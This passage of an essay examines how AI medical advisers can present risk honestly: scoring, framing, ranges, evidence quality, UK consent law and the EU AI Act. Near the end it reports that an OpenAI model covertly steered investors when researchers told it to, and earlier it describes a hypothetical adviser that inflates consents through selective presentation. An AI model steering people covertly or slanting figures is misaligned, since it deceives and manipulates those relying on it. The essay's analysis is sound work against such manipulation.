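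The choice was also financial rather than moral. One provider left every investor with more money, whatever her attitude to risk, so the researchers could count each choice of the other as a mistake. A transplant committee that a chatbot persuades to favour the sicker patient may not have made a mistake. Its members might resist a chatbot more firmly than the investors did, because they care about fairness and will have to defend their decision. But they would have no formula like the one for the fees to check its advice against.

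## What honest communication of uncertainty requires

A patient usually can't check an AI adviser's arithmetic, so she depends on the adviser to present its numbers fairly. Each way a number can mislead her suggests a rule for presenting it. Researchers have tested some of these rules in large experiments, but other rules rest mainly on argument.

### Scoring the estimate

The probabilities have to be calibrated, because good presentation doesn't make a bad estimate accurate. Developers often judge them by the Brier score, the same average of (p − y)² that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used for chatbots' answers. Lower scores are better. For a risk estimate, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model estimates a 2% risk for each of 100 hip patients, and 2 of them suffer the harm. Those two each add (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 to the total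 and the other 98 each add 0.0004, so the average is 0.0196.

The score rewards honest reporting. If the true probability is q and the adviser reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same whatever the adviser reports, so the score is lowest when p equals q. The score is also lower when the reports better separate patients the procedure suits from those it does not (discrimination). In the earlier persuasion example, the hospital's adviser knew exactly whom the procedure suited, but gave 60 patients a calibrated 50% and 40 patients 0%. Its Brier score is 0.15, whereas reporting everything it knew would have scored 0. An auditor who did not know how well the adviser could distinguish the patients might still be impressed by 0.15, since giving every patient 30% would have scored 0.21.

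The score doesn't reflect how much an error matters to the person deciding. Reporting a true risk of 10% as 2% adds only 0.0064 to the expected score, but would lead the hip patient, whose threshold is 5%, to accept an operation she would otherwise refuse. Reporting 50% as 60% adds more, 0.01, although she would refuse either way. The score also barely penalizes an adviser for denying a rare harm. Telling all 100 hip patients that they had no risk would score 0.02, compared with 0.0196 for the honest figure. A hospital therefore also needs to check calibration directly, especially near the thresholds at which patients change their minds. No score of this kind can detect a misleading frame, or an accurate estimate of a harm that the patient doesn't care about.

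### Showing how large the risk is

An honest display gives absolute risks, with the same denominator for every option, because a patient told only that something "doubles the risk" has to guess the starting point. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, cite research in which people given absolute rather than relative risks understood them better and made decisions more in line with their own values. The second finding is more useful because information should bring people's choices closer to their values. A format that merely made more people say yes would not be evidence of better communication.

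The display should also state both frames, such as "2 in 100 have a serious complication and 98 do not". The case for this is less direct. Experiments have found that a single frame can change choices, which is a good reason not to rely on one. That doesn't prove that giving both removes the effect, because the frame that comes first may still have more influence.

### Admitting uncertainty without losing trust

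People who publish figures often leave out the uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make readers trust them less. The best-known test of this fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In its first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

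| | Figure alone | Figure with range | Figure with statement in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but did not significantly reduce trust in the number or the writers. The sentence reduced trust in both. When the researchers combined their four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations.

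They then ran a fifth experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about the labour market answered a few questions. Some versions of the article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and one gave it as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of that version noticed the extra uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

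In the third experiment, readers who saw only a range ("between 17,000 and 215,000") trusted the number less, but readers who saw a central figure followed by the range did not. Putting "estimated" before a figure had no detectable effect on how uncertain it seemed. A chatbot that adds "approximately" to a risk therefore probably tells the patient nothing about how uncertain the figure is.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence that mentioned uncertainty without giving a range lowered it by 0.26.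 Only the sentence significantly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, and the reduction was small.

A patient's risk is a forecast, unlike those figures, which describe the present. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues compared an estimate of current daily deaths with a forecast for the following week. The forecast was about 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Including the range did not significantly reduce trust in either the estimate or the forecast.

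Readers who saw the range, though, rated the numbers about as certain as readers who saw the single figure did. Van der Bles and colleagues had similarly found that halving or doubling a range's width did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Ranges may preserve trust partly because many readers infer little from them. If so, a hospital can worry less about its reputation when it gives a range, but a patient may still not realize that 2% could really be 7%.

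*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of these studies, 23 found no effect in either direction. Only seven were free of major methodological limitations, and most of the 28 involved fictitious communicators. The effect may depend on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found a small gain in credibility when communicators admitted gaps in knowledge, but a small negative effect when they reported disagreement among experts.

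Maximising trust is also an odd goal, because readers ought to trust a shaky figure less. A researcher interviewed in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) makes this point by citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that trust is valuable only when placed in someone who deserves it. The same caution applies to confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users felt less confident in their decisions when they saw the uncertainty in an AI forecast, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed.

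### Saying how good the evidence is

A range shows how far off a figure might be, assuming the method behind it is sound. To judge whether it is, a patient also needs a plain statement of the quality of the evidence. Holst and colleagues tested such statements in two randomised trials, one in the United States and one in Norway, using a real study of whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19. Some participants read a plain-language explanation of the uncertainty. Others read the standard wording of GRADE, a system researchers use to rate evidence, and the rest read no explicit statement.

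In the American trial, 37% of people who read the plain version understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 21% of those who read no statement. The Norwegian figures were 53% and 42%. Across both trials, the plain version roughly doubled the odds that people correctly judged whether enough was known. The results for the GRADE wording were inconclusive, which should concern any hospital that plans to show patients a rating such as "low certainty" copied from a medical journal.

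Half of the summaries also included a margin of error. Between 21% and 36% of the people who saw it understood what it implied about the size of the benefit, compared with at most 4% of those who did not see it. Because most people who saw the margin of error still did not understand it, a display should explain the range in words ("it could be as low as 1 in 100 or as high as 4 in 100").

### Asking what matters to the patient

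An adviser can report some risks accurately and still leave out the one that would decide the matter. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a woman whose insulin-dependent diabetes gave her a 9% to 10% chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, following a policy of withholding the risk because women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. Mrs Montgomery's baby was deprived of oxygen during the delivery and suffered catastrophic injury.

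The lower courts asked whether she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known of the danger to the baby. That danger was small, about 1 in 500 for a nerve injury to the arm and less for brain damage or death, and the courts concluded that she would not. The Supreme Court held that they had asked about the wrong risk. She should have been told about the 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, because it is itself dangerous and traumatic for the mother. An adviser that gave her only the 1 in 500 figure would have made much the same mistake, even if the figure was well calibrated.

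Choosing the right outcomes means asking the patient what she cares about. It makes sense to ask before she sees any numbers, because predictions can change how much people care about other things, and Green and Chen's participants did not seem to notice when this happened. If the hip patient has said beforehand that she would accept up to a 5% chance of serious harm, and then refuses at 2%, she or her surgeon can ask why. She may have thought harder about the harm and want to keep her new answer, or she may realise that a large red figure frightened her.

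The evidence for asking people about their preferences before showing them the figures is indirect. In Haisley and Weber's dictator games, people made less use of unknown odds as an excuse for selfishness if they had already revealed how they felt about such odds. Asking first could also do harm if a patient felt bound by an answer she gave before she understood the choice. Many people can't readily answer "What risk would you accept?", and it may be enough for them to say which outcomes they most hope for and most want to avoid. The adviser should invite them to revise their answers after they have seen the figures.

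The Supreme Court also distinguished medical facts from judgments about what matters. Doctors can say how often an operation causes an injury, but whether to tell the patient is not purely a medical question, because she may have her own reasons for accepting or avoiding the risk. Lady Hale, one of the judges, noted that the obstetrician had called caesareans contrary to mothers' interests. To her, this looked like a view that vaginal birth was morally preferable rather than a purely medical judgment. An AI adviser can hide a similar view in the threshold it uses for a label such as "low risk".

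An adviser should state a probability only for claims that can be checked against an outcome. No outcome can show whether a kidney should go to Ben, so a probability for that claim can't be given a Brier score. The adviser should instead give the reasons on each side and say that reasonable people disagree.

Some patients do not want numbers. The Supreme Court accepted that a patient may decline to hear about risks, just as she may ignore the leaflet that comes with her medicine. A screen that automatically shows the figure takes away that choice. But the freedom to decline should not extend to people who decide for others, because they could use not knowing as an excuse, as many players in Dana, Weber and Kuang's dictator game did.

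### Informing and persuading

Most of these rules assume that the adviser wants the patient to understand her choice, whatever she decides. In *Five rules for evidence communication*, Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) defend that aim for scientists who speak to the public. Their group designs messages to help people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision. Plus magazine's *Be clear be trustworthy* lists the five rules: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate people against misinformation.

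The case for balanced information is partly practical. According to Plus, people with strong prior beliefs may trust balanced information more, so a one-sided message can fail with the people it most needs to reach. The case also rests on what communicators owe their audience. Communicators can't demand trust, but they can be open about what they know and don't know, and let the audience judge.

Even if every display has some influence on patients, it matters in practice whether a hospital aims to inform or persuade them. Suppose it tests two displays. If it keeps the one after which more patients can correctly state their risks, it is informing them. Choosing the display after which more patients agree to surgery would be persuasion. The same display may do better on both measures, but when the results differ, the hospital's choice shows its aim.

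More information about uncertainty can also confuse or mislead people. In focus groups described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, women with less education were confused by a graph showing a confidence interval for the benefit of breast screening, and trusted the information less. Women with more education were more willing to accept the interval and generally wanted patients to see it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that when a chatbot's display marked uncertainty word by word, people agreed with the chatbot more but got no better at detecting its errors. Another detailed display led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the uncertainty marks made them feel the answer had already been checked.

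The evidence on ranges supports testing each addition to a display and dropping those that few people understand. It does not support the broader claim by Osman and others, quoted by Van der Bles and colleagues, that greater transparency about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". A display can also come in layers, as long as the first layer includes any fact likely to reverse the patient's choice.

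The hardest objection to answer is that persuasion may save lives. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which people who learned that the evidence for a measure was of low quality trusted the information less and were less likely to adopt the measure. If a precaution prevents one death for every 10,000 people who take it, and admitting that the evidence is weak reduces uptake from 60% to 50% in a city of a million, then 100,000 fewer people take it and 10 more die.

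But when the evidence is weak, nobody knows whether the figure of one death in 10,000 is right. The precaution might save nobody, or do harm, and the people who followed a confident message will eventually find out. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people a fictitious official statement that a new vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, and concluded that admitting uncertainty at the start protects against a loss of trust when the findings change. Clear information can also achieve some of what persuasion is meant to achieve. Holst and colleagues describe a trial of instructions for COVID-19 home tests in which 33% of people who read the officially authorised instructions failed to quarantine when they should have, compared with 14% of those who read a clearer version. Instructions aren't neutral facts, so the trial doesn't settle the argument, but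 the improvement came from clarity and not from overstating the evidence.

The argument for persuasion is strongest where one person's choice endangers others, as in an epidemic. It is much weaker for a hip replacement, because the patient bears nearly all the harm herself. A surgeon who thinks the patient should have the operation can say so openly. The patient can then disagree, which she couldn't do if the surgeon had slanted the numbers instead. The Supreme Court said that doctors should explain why they consider one option medically preferable, after making sure that the patient knows the considerations for and against each.

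### What the law asks for

*Montgomery* set the standard for disclosure in UK law. A doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risk in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The doctor need not disclose this information if doing so would seriously harm the patient's health, or in an emergency when the patient cannot decide.

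The court added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the benefit matters to her and what the alternatives are. This fits the hip patient's rule, under which a 2% risk would decide the matter for someone with a 1% threshold but make no difference to someone with a 20% threshold. An AI adviser that reported only complications above a fixed cutoff, such as 1%, would therefore not reliably meet the standard. An adviser that listed every complication in the database would not reliably meet it either, because the court said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical information or by routinely collecting her signature.

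To the objection that consultations are too short for such conversations, the judges answered that the law has to oblige even hurried doctors to pause. An AI system that explains the risks at home, as in the Consent-GPT proposal, could make that duty easier to meet.

A later case limits the patient's control over the comparison. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that the Supreme Court left doctors to judge which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support their view. A doctor still cannot mention only their preferred treatment. But if accepted practice does not count physiotherapy as a reasonable alternative for a badly worn hip, the surgeon need not offer it, even if the patient would like to compare it with surgery.

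Medical law governs the doctor, and the European Union's AI Act also governs the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the ..." of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) introduced guidance on the ban, but this guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

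The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains when the ban applies under the guidelines. Someone must market an AI system, put it into service or use it, and the system must use a forbidden technique. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link.

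The hospital that obtained 60 consents when only 30 of the patients were suitable might break this rule. Thirty people undergo a procedure they would have refused if the adviser had given them all the information it had, and an unnecessary procedure could well count as significant physical harm. It is harder to say whether the hospital used a manipulative or deceptive technique. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting cognitive biases or other vulnerabilities, and they treat persuasion as lawful when the system is transparent and gives accurate information. The hospital's percentages are accurate, but the hospital is hardly transparent if it hides that it mixed suitable and unsuitable patients together.

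The ban does not require intention, so a hospital whose software had found the same display by maximising consents could also be liable, unless the effect was incidental and the hospital had taken suitable precautions. On this point the law is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, but in other ways it is much narrower than an ethical standard would be. A clinic that reports only the survival rate to fill its operating lists with patients who will mostly benefit has steered them but has probably not caused significant harm. A chatbot that gives a made-up risk figure does not fall under the ban if its provider has warned users that it can make such mistakes.

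In the constitution it issued for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to express neither more nor less confidence than they have, and to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, which resembles Chwang's standard for valid consent. OpenAI also forbids models to steer users through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis in pursuit of an agenda of their own. These rules are goals, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini still steered investors covertly when Greubel and colleagues told it to. A hospital should therefore test how its adviser behaves under the hospital's own instructions.

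### The 2% message, rewritten

The hip patient's screen might say only this:

> Your risk of serious complications is 2%.

A better adviser would begin with questions. It would ask what she hopes the operation will do for her, which outcomes she most wants to avoid, roughly what chance of serious harm she would accept, and whether she wants to see figures. Suppose she answers that she wants less pain, that she has to be able to help her husband out of bed, that she would accept about a 5% chance of serious harm, and that she does want figures. The message could then read as follows (all the details except the 2% and its range are invented for the example):

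> Of 100 people with a similar age, blood tests and medical history who have this operation, about 2 have a serious complication (death, a stroke, a heart attack or an infection that needs another operation) within 90 days, and about 98 do not. Of 100 similar people who have physiotherapy instead, fewer than 1 has any of these problems in the same period. A year after the operation, about 85 of 100 people have much less pain and about 15 do not. With physiotherapy, about 30 have much less pain and about 70 do not. The 2 in 100 is an estimate, and the true figure for people like you could be as low as 1 in 100 or as high as 4 in 100. It comes from 6,000 operations at three hospitals, and it closely matched the results of 1,500 later operations. It does not take into account how frail a person is, but your surgeon can tell you whether that matters in your case. You told us that you need to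 help your husband out of bed. We have no reliable figure for how soon you could do that, but your physiotherapist can tell you what other patients have managed. You also said that you would accept a risk of about 5 in 100, and you can change that answer if you feel differently now. We cannot tell from these figures whether less pain is worth the risk to you. Your surgeon can tell you which option he or she recommends, and why.

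The new message does not label the risk "low" or include a "95% confident" claim that surgery is right for her. It states that there is no figure for one of the things she cares about most, so she is less likely to forget it while weighing the complications that do have figures. The whole range of 1 to 4 in 100 is below the risk she said she would accept. If the range were 1 to 7 in 100, the message should state that it crosses her limit and suggest a second opinion.

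It is also about 40 times as long as the original. A hospital could show the first two paragraphs immediately and put most of the rest behind a button. But for a visibly frail patient, the sentence about frailty belongs at the top.

Several parts of the message are supported by evidence, but a hospital would have to test them together. It could ask patients afterwards what they think their risk is and how sure they are of it, then compare their answers with the estimate and its range. It could also show half of the patients a version that puts "98 do not" before "2 do". If the order changed how many patients agreed to surgery, the wording would still be influencing their decisions.
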